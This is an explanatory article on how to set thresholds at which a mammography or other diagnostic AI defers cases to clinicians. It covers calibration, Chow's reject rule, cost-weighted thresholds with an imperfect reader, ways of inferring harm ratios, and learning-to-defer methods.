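# When Should a Medical AI Hand a Case to a Clinician? Setting Deferral Thresholds When the Model Misjudges Its Own Reliability

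## What does it mean for a diagnostic AI to defer to a clinician?

A diagnostic AI is a program that uses a medical image, a tissue slide or a patient's record to estimate whether the patient has a disease. A hospital can give the estimate to a clinician who still decides every case, or it can let the program decide some cases and pass the others to a clinician. Passing a case to a clinician is called *deferral*. In most systems, the program gives each case a score, such as an estimated risk of cancer, and that score alone determines whether the program defers. The *deferral threshold* is the score at which the decision switches between the program and the clinician. The threshold has to catch the model's mistakes, but the score comes from the same model, and a model's estimate of its own reliability can be wrong.

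### One mammogram, four arrangements

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) invites a 58-year-old woman with no symptoms for a screening mammogram every three years. Its *Breast screening pathway requirements* call for *double reading*, in which two qualified people read every examination, so screening 1,000 women takes 2,000 reads. If both readers find nothing, the woman gets a normal result. If both find something suspicious, they *recall* her for more imaging, a clinical examination and sometimes a needle biopsy. If they disagree, a third reader may settle the case, which is called *arbitration*, or the two may discuss it until they reach a consensus; guideline work by the European Commission treats these as alternatives. If the readers disagreed on 30 of the 1,000 examinations and all 30 went to arbitration, that would add 30 reads to the 2,000. The United States mostly relies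 on a single reader, as *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* notes.

Now suppose an AI scores every mammogram from 1 to 10 and gives this one a 2. The workflow determines what happens next. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies covering about a million examinations, and its classification includes four different routes the woman's mammogram could take.

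The least intrusive arrangement is for the AI to advise on every case. It displays its score and marks suspicious areas, and two radiologists still read each image as they did before. This doesn't reduce the number of reads, but it can make them faster. The review cites a German nationwide study, PRAIM, in which the median reading time fell from 67 to 39 seconds.

Under reader allocation, the AI's score determines whether one or two radiologists read an examination. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, sent examinations with a score of 10 to two radiologists and all others to one, which cut initial reads by 44%. A mammogram with a score of 2 would have one reader instead of two.

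In automatic clearing, the AI reports the lowest-scoring examinations as normal and no clinician reads them. One simulation in the review cleared everything scoring 3 or less, a cut-off the researchers chose in advance to remove about half of all examinations, and left the rest to two radiologists. European regulation now permits a version of this. The Berlin company Vara announced its system's certification on 2 September 2026, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). At least one radiologist must still read every examination that the system does not classify as normal, MedTech Dive reports.

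Decision referral adds a second cut-off near the top of the AI's scoring scale. In a Danish simulation, the AI cleared women with scores below 5 and recalled those with scores above 9.989, in both cases without anyone checking its decision. Two radiologists read the cases in between.

Only automatic clearing and decision referral involve deferral in the strict sense defined in *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017). Under that definition, the model either makes a prediction, which becomes the output of the whole system, or outputs PASS, in which case the human's decision becomes the output. The paper's simplest version has two thresholds with PASS between them, which is decision referral. Automatic clearing is the one-sided form, in which the AI may close a case as normal but never as abnormal. Under advice and reader allocation, a person makes the final decision on every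 mammogram, and the AI only affects how much human attention each one gets. *Coverage*, the share of cases the AI decides without a clinician, is therefore 0% under those two arrangements, compared with about 50% in the simulation that cleared scores up to 3.

The literature uses "defer" more loosely than this. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* describes an AI that acts as the second of two readers, with disagreements "deferred" to another human. By then, a person has already read every case, and the AI has one vote. In MASAI, radiologists recalled women whose AI risk scores were in the top 1% unless they saw an obvious false positive, which is close to letting the AI decide, subject to a human veto.

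Most of the safety risk in decision referral is at the low end of the scale, where the AI clears women automatically. A woman who is wrongly cleared may not see a clinician until she has symptoms or receives her next invitation, up to three years later. Automatic recall still passes the case to clinicians, who have a good chance of discovering a mistake, although this happens later and costs more than referring the case to them at the start.

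### Counting the errors

*Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* gives round figures for England. Of 1,000 women screened, 8 receive a cancer diagnosis, and about 3 of the other 992 go on to have an *interval cancer*, one that comes to light after a normal result and before the next screen. (The latest detection rate, for 2024/25, is slightly higher, at 9.0 per 1,000, in NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026).)

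*Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags. The English programme finds 8 of every 11 cancers, a sensitivity of 73%. The other 3 are interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. But in 80% of interval cancers the earlier mammogram showed no sign of disease, so screening could have caught only about 0.6 of the 3. Counting only those as misses raises sensitivity to 8 out of 8.6, or 93%. What counts as a miss matters for judging an AI, because a study that never follows up women with normal results cannot count the cancers its AI wrongly cleared. Only seven of the 13 studies in Sossavi and colleagues' review linked negative screens to a cancer registry.

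*Specificity* is the share of people without the disease who test negative. The *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards* accept a recall rate of under 4% at repeat screens. If a service screened 1,000 women, 11 of whom had cancer, and recalled 40, including 8 of those with cancer, it would have recalled 32 of the 989 women without cancer, giving a specificity of about 97%.

*Prevalence* is the share of the tested group who have the disease, and in screening it is very low. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, studied 114,229 mammograms from one American centre, of which 864 (0.76%) had cancer. A program that called all of them normal would have been right more than 99% of the time, so accuracy is close to meaningless here. Low prevalence can also make a clearing rule look safer than it is.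 At one threshold, an open-source model called Mirai had a sensitivity of 74%, a specificity of 75% and a coverage of 75%. Only 0.26% of the examinations it cleared had cancer, but that amounts to 223 cancers, about a quarter of the total.

### Calibration and error ranking

A score can be judged on its calibration and its error ranking. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 10% of the cases a model gives a 10% risk have the disease. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, write the condition as P(Y = 1 | h(X) = p) = p for every p, where h(X) is the model's output for case X and Y = 1 means disease. *Error ranking* is how well a confidence score places the model's wrong answers below its right ones, whether or not the numbers are calibrated. In a yes-or-no diagnosis, risk converts easily to confidence, so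 a model that estimates a 2% risk of cancer and reports "normal" is 98% confident.

Suppose a model diagnoses ten cases and gets eight right. The table sets two invented confidence scores beside its answers.

| Case | Model's answer | Confidence, score A | Confidence, score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 99% | 80% |
| 2 | right | 99% | 80% |
| 3 | right | 98% | 80% |
| 4 | right | 98% | 80% |
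| 5 | right | 97% | 80% |
| 6 | right | 97% | 80% |
| 7 | right | 96% | 80% |
| 8 | right | 96% | 80% |
| 9 | wrong | 92% | 80% |
| 10 | wrong | 91% | 80% |

Score A ranks the errors perfectly, since both wrong answers have the lowest confidence, but it is badly calibrated, with an average confidence of 96.3% and an accuracy of 80%. Score B is perfectly calibrated, because it assigns 80% to every case and the model is right in exactly 80% of them, but it can't be used to separate wrong answers from right ones. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, sorts cases into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. With ten equal bins, it is 0.163 for A and 0 for B, so anyone choosing between the scores on that measure alone would pick B.

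Whether a deferral rule needs calibrated confidence scores or only a good ranking of cases depends on the form of the rule. A rule that hands over the least confident fifth of cases needs only ranking. With score A it catches both errors, while with score B it picks two cases at random. A rule that hands over every case below 90% confidence also needs the confidence values to be accurate. With score A it hands over nothing and misses both errors, while with score B it hands over all ten cases, which is safe but saves no work. A hospital that bases its threshold on the harm of a missed cancer is using the second kind of rule, so it needs calibration as well as ranking.

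Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Replacing score A's values with lower numbers in the same order would fix it, but no relabelling can separate cases that score B gives the same value. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales all of a model's confidences with one parameter, improved ranking only modestly. Outside medicine, *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) found a milder version of score A's problem in models that label the sentiment of text. Their reported confidence differed visibly from their accuracy, yet withholding the least confident answers often improved performance on the rest.

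*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* gives an example from mammography, a tool that sorts examinations into low, intermediate and elevated risk. In ordinary patients, radiologists found 0.6, 10.4 and 136 cancers per 1,000 in the three categories. In women with earlier breast surgery, they found 0.7, 8.1 and 48.5. The rate still rose with each category, but the elevated-risk rate after surgery was only about a third of the usual rate. Rates in the low category, the one that matters for automatic clearing, look similar in both groups, but the confidence interval after surgery runs from 0.1 to 4.1, so a large difference is possible.

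Strong and colleagues point out that when most patients are healthy, most cases fall into the lowest-risk bins and dominate the expected calibration error. A model can then score well even if its higher probabilities are badly off. To correct for this, they propose giving extra weight to bins with few cases.

### What a deferral rule has to know

Any rule for deferring cases to a clinician needs three quantities: how likely the AI is to be wrong on a given case, how likely the clinician is to be wrong on it, and how much weight to give each kind of error and each minute of the clinician's reading time. A rule that omits one of these implicitly assumes a value for it.

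Designers most often leave out the clinician's error. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment and passes them to a doctor who is even worse at it. The model should then keep the case, even though it is uncertain. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* distinguishes triage, which is measured by withholding doubtful answers, from correction, which depends on whoever handles those answers next. In Bernstein and colleagues' data, radiologists had recalled 141 of the 223 women whose cancers the AI would have cleared and had missed the other 82. Clearing cases at that threshold would therefore have missed 141 more cancers than the care these women actually received, before accounting for any change in how radiologists read when they have fewer scans.

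A missed cancer and a needless recall are not equally harmful, and each reading takes a clinician's time. At 67 seconds a read, double reading of 1,000 examinations takes roughly 37 hours and finds about 8 cancers.

A hospital can estimate its clinicians' error rates from audits and debate costs openly. The AI's chance of being wrong on a particular mammogram is harder to estimate, because the system has to do it at the moment of decision, before anyone has the answer. This estimate, sometimes called the model's self-knowledge, is fitted to past cases and can fail for the same reason the diagnosis fails. If nothing in the model's training separates a rare tumour from normal tissue, the model will miss the tumour and also report a low chance of error. A confidence threshold does not defer such a *confident error*, a wrong answer given with high confidence. The estimate can also become less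 accurate over time. Vara warns that performance can drift with new hardware, new sites or a changing screening population. These are all examples of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a model meets in use and those used to train it or set its threshold. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* offers a way to test self-knowledge by training a second predictor to forecast the model's mistakes. If the second predictor forecasts them better than the model's own confidence does, that confidence omits available information.

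The same ideas apply to language models. Strong and colleagues built one that reads MRI reports and outputs a probability that the patient has a given disorder, along with the best reason for and against that diagnosis. Their rule measures confidence as twice the distance from 50%, so a probability of 60% scores 0.2 and one of 95% scores 0.9. Reports that score below a threshold go to a clinician with both reasons.

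A language model may also answer "I don't know". This works as a PASS if it triggers a handover, as it can in a hospital system, but it is only a refusal when a patient is talking to the model at home and no clinician is waiting to take the case. Hospital staff also have less control over this answer than over a numerical cut-off. They can move a cut-off from 0.2 to 0.4, but the point at which a model starts to answer "I don't know" depends on its training and instructions, and nobody can look it up.

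## Where should the threshold lie if the model's probabilities are correct?

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model estimates a woman's risk of cancer at 2%. The hospital must still decide whether to clear her, recall her or pay a radiologist to review her case. The best choice depends on how much harm each mistake does and how accurate the radiologist is.

### Chow's reject rule

The mathematics began outside medicine. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can either classify an input or reject it, giving no answer. Every wrong answer carries a loss of 1, every rejection a loss of c, and a right answer no loss. For example, if a woman's risk of cancer is p, the answer "normal" is wrong with probability p and "cancer" is wrong with probability 1 − p. The system would give the likelier answer, so the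 expected loss from answering is the smaller of p and 1 − p. It should reject whenever that loss is above c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) expresses the result as three zones. The system answers "normal" if p is below c, answers "cancer" if p is above 1 − c, and rejects in between. With c = 0.05, it answers only when p is below 5% or above 95%. If c were more than 0.5, the system should never reject, because even a coin toss has an average loss of only 0.5. The exact value of p matters only near the boundaries. With c = 0.2, for example, the system answers "cancer" whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

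Chow's rule requires the true p, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) considers the rule unsuitable when p is estimated from data, as it always is in a hospital. Even with the true p, two of the rule's assumptions fit medicine badly. It treats a missed cancer and a needless recall as equally bad, and it gives every rejection the same penalty, as if whoever took the case next always got it right.

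Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, considered a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat immediately. They derived a "testing" threshold for the probability of disease, below which the doctor should neither test nor treat, and a "test-treatment" threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing. Deferral has the same structure, with the clinician's review in place of the test.

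### Adding a reader who makes mistakes

Let M be the extra harm of missing a cancer compared with finding it now, F the extra harm of a false alarm compared with sending a healthy woman home, and k the cost of a read. The reader has sensitivity s and specificity t. If double reading is the norm, s and t describe the two readers and any arbitration together, and k covers all their time. The AI has three options for a woman with risk p.

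| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Clear her | pM |
| Defer to the reader | k + p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)(1 − t)F |
| Recall her without a read | (1 − p)F |

The expected loss from deferring has three parts. The hospital always pays for the read. The woman has cancer with probability p, and the reader then misses it with probability 1 − s. She is healthy with probability 1 − p, and the reader then recalls her needlessly with probability 1 − t.

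Clearing beats deferring when pM is less than k + p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)(1 − t)F. Collecting the terms in p gives p[sM + (1 − t)F] < k + (1 − t)F, so the lower threshold is

**[k + (1 − t)F] / [sM + (1 − t)F]**

The numerator is the loss from sending a healthy woman to the reader, which comes from the read and the chance of a needless recall. The main term in the denominator, sM, is the harm the reader prevents when the woman has cancer.

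Recalling beats deferring when (1 − p)F is less than the cost of deferring. The same steps give the upper threshold:

**[tF − k] / [(1 − s)M + tF]**

If the reader never errs, s and t are both 1, and the thresholds simplify to k/M and 1 − k/F. Setting M and F to 1 then gives Chow's thresholds, c and 1 − c. With k = 0, the general formulas match those for testing and treating tuberculosis in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023).

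Deferral is worthwhile at some level of risk only if the lower threshold is below the upper one, which requires k to be less than (s + t − 1) × MF/(M + F). If k is larger, the AI should decide every case, using a single cut-off at F/(M + F). A reader who guesses has s + t = 1, so is not worth consulting however small k is.

### A worked example

This mammography example uses invented values. Losses are measured in needless recalls, so a needless recall has a loss of F = 1, a missed cancer has a loss of M = 100, and a read has a loss of k = 0.05. The reader has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.97.

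The lower threshold is (0.05 + 0.03) / (80 + 0.03), or about 0.10%. The upper threshold is (0.97 − 0.05) / (20 + 0.97), or about 4.4%. So the AI clears women whose risk is below 1 in 1,000, recalls women whose risk is above about 1 in 23, and defers the rest. The table shows the expected loss from each action at five levels of risk, with the lowest in bold.

| Risk of cancer | Clear | Defer | Recall without a read |
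|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | **0.05** | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 0.5% | 0.50 | **0.18** | 1.00 |
| 2% | 2.00 | **0.48** | 0.98 |
| 4.9% | 4.90 | 1.06 | **0.95** |
| 10% | 10.00 | 2.08 | **0.90** |

More than 95% of the women just above the upper threshold are healthy. The threshold is this low because the reader misses one cancer in five. At a risk of 10%, asking the reader first prevents nearly all the needless recalls, which lowers the expected loss by about 0.87, but it also sends 2% of the women home with undetected cancer, which raises the loss by 2. This assumes that s stays at 0.8 however high the AI's score is. A radiologist who can see the score may look harder and miss fewer cancers, which would raise the upper threshold. With s = 0.9, it would be 8.4%, while the lower threshold would fall only from 0.10% to 0.09%.

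If the rules forbid automatic recall, the AI defers everything above the lower threshold. That threshold doesn't change, because it depends only on how clearing compares with deferring. The s used to set it should be the reader's sensitivity on cancers the AI scores low, which may also be harder for people to detect. In Bernstein and colleagues' study of Mirai, radiologists had caught only 63% of the cancers the AI would have cleared. Using s = 0.63 in the example raises the lower threshold to 0.13%.

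That is still far stricter than the clearing rule in the same study. The women cleared by that rule had an average cancer rate of 0.26%, so the riskiest of them must have had at least that much risk. The threshold is the highest risk a woman can have and still be cleared by the AI. Given the invented figures used to set it, the rule cleared too many women.

### How the stakes move the thresholds

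If a missed cancer is twice as harmful, the lower threshold halves to about 0.05%. The other combinations are less obvious.

| Change to the example | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None (M = 100, F = 1) | 0.100% | 4.39% |
| M doubles | 0.050% | 2.25% |
| F doubles | 0.137% | 8.61% |
| M and F both double | 0.069% | 4.51% |

Doubling M roughly halves both thresholds. The lower threshold falls because the reader prevents twice as much harm, so more women at that end should have a read. The upper threshold falls because the reader's own misses do twice as much harm, so fewer women at that end should have one.

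Doubling F nearly doubles the upper threshold but raises the lower one by only 37%. This is because recalling a healthy woman outright incurs all of F, while deferring a low-risk woman risks only 3% of it, and the main drawback of deferring her is the radiologist's time. When both harms double, the thresholds move apart because the radiologist's time matters less relative to the harm a second opinion could prevent.

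The difference is much larger when one threshold is near 0% and the other near 100%. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study by Boyles and colleagues, who gave clinicians hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis and calculated thresholds from their choices. For stable inpatients, a test was worth doing when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For unstable inpatients, whom a missed diagnosis could kill, the range was 0.08% to 23%. The lower threshold fell about a hundredfold and the upper one about fourfold, but the odds, p/(1 − p), fell by a factor of about 110 at both. With k = 0, the odds at both thresholds are proportional to F/M. Dividing the odds by 110 reduces a small probability by about the same factor, but reduces a probability near 100% by a much smaller one.

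A rule such as "let the AI decide whenever its confidence is above 95%" allows for none of this. It is Chow's rule with c = 0.05, which is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful and the reader makes no errors. In the example, the confidence thresholds are 99.9% for reporting "normal" and 4.4% for recalling. The 95% rule would clear a woman with a 4.9% risk of cancer, at an expected harm of 4.9, compared with 0.95 for recalling her. If 11 in 1,000 women have cancer and the model is calibrated, the rule would also clear at least 78% of women, however harmful a missed cancer is. At most 22% can have a risk of 5% or above, because otherwise the average risk would exceed 1.1%.

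Researchers still tune deferral this way. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) studied models that trace blood vessels in images of the retina and hand doubtful pixels to a person. The best combination removed about 80% of errors while deferring 25% of pixels. The measure of success counts a missed vessel and a false one equally, so a clinic can't tell from the result whether the remaining errors are the harmful ones.

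### Inferring the costs from what screening programmes do

A hospital can't look up M and F, which cover very different harms. A needless recall brings temporary anxiety and the cost of more tests, while a miss may delay diagnosis and can lower women's confidence in screening, as *Survival among women diagnosed with screen-detected or interval breast cancer* notes. One way to get a ratio is to assume that radiologists already weigh these harms correctly and infer the ratio from their decisions.

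A radiologist who recalls more patients finds more cancers, but each extra cancer brings more false alarms than the last. If the radiologist stops where finding one more cancer would bring 162 more false alarms, the implied M/F is 162. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) takes this American figure from earlier work by Abbey and colleagues. Fan's team, most of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, derived a lower figure of 111 for European double reading from older data by Otten and colleagues.

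Newer data give a much lower M/F. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) collected 40,829 ratings of suspicion, made on a continuous scale by 21 Dutch radiologists during normal work, and then followed the women for cancer. The radiologists flagged 2.26% of examinations. Flagging 5 more per 1,000 would have found an estimated 0.14 more cancers per 1,000, with about 35 false alarms for each extra cancer. Flagging 5 fewer would have missed 0.27 more cancers per 1,000 and avoided about 18 false alarms for each. If Dutch radiologists flag at the optimal rate, M/F is between about 18 and 35.

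The choice of ratio makes a large difference to the example, with k, s and t unchanged.

| Source of the ratio | M/F | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, United States | 162 | 0.06% | 2.8% |
| Fan and colleagues, Europe | 111 | 0.09% | 4.0% |
| Van der Waal and colleagues, extra recalls | 35 | 0.29% | 11.5% |
| Van der Waal and colleagues, fewer recalls | 18 | 0.55% | 20.1% |

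Probably none of these ratios measures what women or radiologists value. Dutch radiologists work to a national recall target of under 2.5%, so their behaviour partly reflects the target. Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that the current recall rate is about right because the curve of cancers found against examinations flagged bends there, but the bend doesn't measure harm. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is as bad as 100 needless recalls should want the Dutch to recall more, because each extra cancer found would bring 35 false alarms.

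Fan and colleagues also applied their ratio to a simulation by Larsen and colleagues that automatically cleared the lowest-scoring 30%, 50% or 70% of 122,969 Norwegian mammograms. All three cutoffs reduced both recalls and cancers found, and at a ratio of 111 the additional missed cancers outweighed the avoided recalls each time. The net loss was equivalent to about 10, 19 and 69 needless recalls per 1,000 women, respectively. Their measure leaves out reading workload, though they suggest that the time saved might make up for a small loss.

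Automatic clearing can become worthwhile once k, the cost of reading an examination, is included. If k is 0.05 of the cost of a needless recall, clearing 30%, 50% or 70% of examinations saves the equivalent of 15, 25 or 35 needless recalls per 1,000 examinations. That is enough to justify clearing 30% or 50%, but not 70%. At k = 0.03, none of the three is worthwhile. Whether to clear examinations automatically can therefore depend on the cost of a radiologist's time, which also changes with the workload.

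### Asking clinicians and patients

Another approach is to ask people for a threshold and convert it into a ratio of harms. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. At 20% the odds are 1 to 4, so he treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

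Decision-curve analysis compares models by their net benefit at each threshold. Net benefit is the share of patients who are true positives minus the share who are false positives, with the false positives multiplied by the odds at the threshold. Plotting it across a range of thresholds shows which model does best for people who weigh the harms of false positives and missed cases differently. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) proposes labelling the threshold axis "preference".

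*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works in the other direction, from harms to a threshold. Its example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The paper puts the chance of death or severe illness at 95% after a missed cancer and 15% after a detected one, so detection lowers the risk by 80 percentage points. Needless surgery carries a 5% risk of serious complications. The benefit of detection is therefore 16 times the harm of needless surgery, which puts the threshold at 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

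A threshold of 31% produced the fewest errors in their data. At their cancer rate of 41%, lowering the threshold to 6% would mean about 41 fewer missed cancers and 142 more false alarms per 1,000 patients. That is 101 more errors in total, but 6% is the better choice when one missed cancer counts as much as 16 false alarms.

A ratio is meaningful only for a specific action. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers sending a cell sample for expert review or a confirmatory tissue test at risks of 5% to 30%, and gives the implied ratios as 19 to 1 and 2.3 to 1. These ratios weigh a missed malignancy against an unnecessary escalation, which is much less harmful than unnecessary surgery. In the mammography example, the lower threshold of 0.10% implies a ratio of about 1,000 to 1, although M/F is only 100. The needless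 action at that threshold is a read, which has a loss of 0.08 including the chance of a false alarm, and the reader catches only 80% of the cancers. A committee that used "100 to 1" to set the deferral threshold at 1% would set it ten times too high.

Patients' answers vary even more. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* found that people would accept 205 false positives to save one life. It compares this with a breast cancer study that found 47.8, and with a survey in which 63% of women thought 500 or more reasonable and 37% would accept 10,000. These ratios are per life saved, but most missed cancers don't cause a death that earlier detection would have prevented. If one in ten did, for example, 205 false positives per life saved would add about 20 to M.

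*Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between imaginary options and researchers infer how much each feature matters. On average, the 1,018 UK respondents gave one false negative about the same weight as 11 false positives. But the options listed deaths separately, so that figure leaves out the worst consequence of a missed cancer. About two-thirds of the respondents belonged to a group that would probably choose screening even if it had only harms. About a quarter traded benefits against harms in the way the formulas assume, so an average ratio describes a minority of the public.

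### Different diseases, different thresholds

Harms also differ between conditions. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* observes that clinicians may treat malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

Two findings on the same chest X-ray can also need different thresholds. A pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, can become fatal within hours. A slow-growing tumour may do little extra harm if a doctor finds it some months later. Suppose M is 1,000 for the pneumothorax and 10 for the tumour, again invented values, and everything else is as in the mammography example. The AI could then rule out the pneumothorax only at a risk below 0.01%, but could rule out the tumour at any risk below 1%. A product with one confidence setting for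 all findings would be too lax for the pneumothorax or too cautious for the tumour. For the pneumothorax, s should include only the cases a reader finds in time to help.

### Can these harms share a scale?

Many people would object to adding together the harm of a needless recall, the harm of a missed cancer and minutes of a radiologist's time, because they may seem too different in kind. A needless recall means a few anxious weeks, a missed cancer can mean an early death, and the two harms fall on different women. Clinicians' behaviour gives the objection some support. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, calculated thresholds for treating tuberculosis were mostly around a 2% to 3% probability of disease, but doctors said they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation is that they consider harm they cause by treating worse than harm they allow by not treating. *The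 threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) also criticises the original threshold model for not explicitly including the decision-maker's values.

Any threshold implies a ratio between the harms of a false negative and a false positive. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* gives the conversion, in which acting at a risk of p treats one false negative as equivalent to (1 − p)/p false positives. A hospital that refuses to discuss the ratio still has one, possibly one that nobody there would defend. Setting a limit instead, such as a maximum number of missed cancers per 1,000 women, also implies a ratio, because the limit leads to a threshold.

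The reply convinces me that the costs should be stated, but it doesn't show that the stated costs are right. For deferral, a single threshold isn't even enough to determine the ratio. A lower threshold of 0.10% fits M = 100 with k = 0.05 and M = 200 with k = 0.13 equally well.

Some preferences are also unrelated to errors. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, surveyed 802 Australians eligible for breast screening. Respondents strongly disliked AI clearing very-low-risk women without a specialist, and would have needed their results 21 days sooner to accept it. The formulas can include this dislike as a fixed penalty for each mammogram that no person reads, subtracted from the numerator of the lower threshold. That numerator is 0.08 in the worked example, so if having no person read her mammogram bothered each woman even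 a twelfth as much as a needless recall, the AI should clear nobody.

A range reflects this disagreement better than a single number would. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking people for the highest and lowest number of false positives they would tolerate to find one true case. If a screening programme settled on an M/F of 50 to 200, the lower threshold in the example would fall between 0.20% and 0.05%. The AI could clear women below 0.05% at either end of the range, so the programme would only need to debate what to do with women between 0.05% and 0.20%.

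## How does a system learn which cases to hand over?

The threshold formulas use the same reader sensitivity and specificity for every case. But readers are more accurate on some cases than on others, and they may be least accurate where the AI is unsure, as with the melanomas without pigment. A threshold on the AI's confidence doesn't account for these differences.

Suppose a hospital has 200 past mammograms, half of them of dense breasts, in which tumours are harder to see. The figures are invented.

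| Mammograms | AI right | Clinician right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of dense breasts | 80 | 70 |
| 100 others | 90 | 98 |

Suppose an AI and a clinician each read the same 200 mammograms, 100 of dense breasts and 100 of non-dense breasts. The AI gets 80 of the dense cases and 90 of the others right, or 170 in total. The clinician gets 70 and 98 right, or 168 in total. If the AI reports 80% confidence on the dense cases and 90% on the others, it is perfectly calibrated. A rule that defers every case below 85% confidence hands the dense cases to the clinician and gets 70 + 90 = 160 right, fewer than either would get alone. Handing over the other cases instead gets 80 + 98 = 178 right. Better calibration can't fix the first rule, because the rule doesn't account for the clinician's accuracy on each group.

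*Learning to defer* means training a system on records of AI and human performance to choose whether the AI or a human decides each case. The component that makes this choice is called the *rejector*.

### The learning-to-defer loss

For a case x, let y be the true diagnosis, h(x) the AI's answer and m the clinician's. The rejector's output r(x) is 0 if the AI decides and 1 if the clinician does. Training tries to minimise the average over all cases of

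**(1 − r(x)) × [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) × [m ≠ y]**

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The loss counts the AI's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the clinician's mistakes on the rest. Replacing the brackets with the harms M and F, and adding the cost of a read k to each deferral, gives the expected costs used for the thresholds, except that the reader's accuracy can now vary from case to case.

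Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer with a loss of this form. They proved that if the human has the same expected loss on every case, the method reduces to rejection with a fixed penalty, as in Chow's rule. They also trained a model on health insurance records to predict whether patients had other serious illnesses, and simulated the human with a second model given extra information. To make the simulated human less reliable for men, they flipped its answers for them 30% of the time. The learned rejector deferred more women and fewer men than ordinary rejection did, and the best combinations of model and simulated human were more accurate than either alone. A pair of thresholds on the model's score could not have adapted in this way, because they don't take the patient's sex into account.

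### Deferral as one more diagnosis

That loss is hard to minimise directly because it counts mistakes. A small change to the model usually leaves the count unchanged, which gives no indication of how to adjust the model. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is *consistent* if the rule that minimises it also minimises the original loss.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the first consistent surrogate that works for any number of diagnoses. They treat "defer" as an extra diagnosis. A mammography model would output three numbers that add up to 1, for "normal", "cancer" and "defer", and the loss on each training case would be

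**−log(output for the true diagnosis) − [m = y] × log(output for "defer")**

The first term of the loss rewards the model for the right diagnosis, and the second rewards it for deferring, but only on cases the clinician got right. If the clinician's chance of being right on a case is q, the loss is lowest when the outputs are P(normal)/(1 + q), P(cancer)/(1 + q) and q/(1 + q). The model chooses the option with the largest output, so it defers when the clinician is more likely to be right than the model's best answer.

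For a woman with a 30% risk of cancer and a clinician who is right 80% of the time on cases like hers, the outputs for "normal", "cancer" and "defer" are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44, so the model defers. If the clinician were right only 60% of the time, the outputs would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the model would answer "normal". A hospital that cares more about missed cancers than false alarms would need the general version of the loss, which allows any penalties for errors and deferrals.

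A simpler method trains one model to diagnose and another to predict whether the clinician will be right, then compares their confidence. This method is also consistent, but the diagnostic model can't specialise. Mozannar and Sontag give the example of a simple model for two groups of patients, where an expert is already good at the larger group. When the model is trained alone, it fits neither group because it has to cover both. Joint training allows it to fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

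In simulations of this situation, a variant of joint training whose classifier ignores every training case the expert got right beat the separate method by 6.4 percentage points on average. The standard version of joint training only matched the separate method, but Verma and Nalisnick (2022) point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that it is the only version with a proof of consistency. On a set of everyday photographs with only 2,000 training images, the standard version reached 70.1% accuracy, against 62.3% for the separate method, which has to train two networks on the same few images.

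Mozannar and Sontag also tested their method on chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who was always right when the image showed a support device, such as a tube, and right 70% of the time otherwise. Their method did better than the alternatives at every level of coverage. A plain confidence threshold did worst, partly because it never deferred an image that the model had called negative. Disease was rare enough that the model had very high confidence in all its negatives, including the wrong ones, which in screening are missed cancers.

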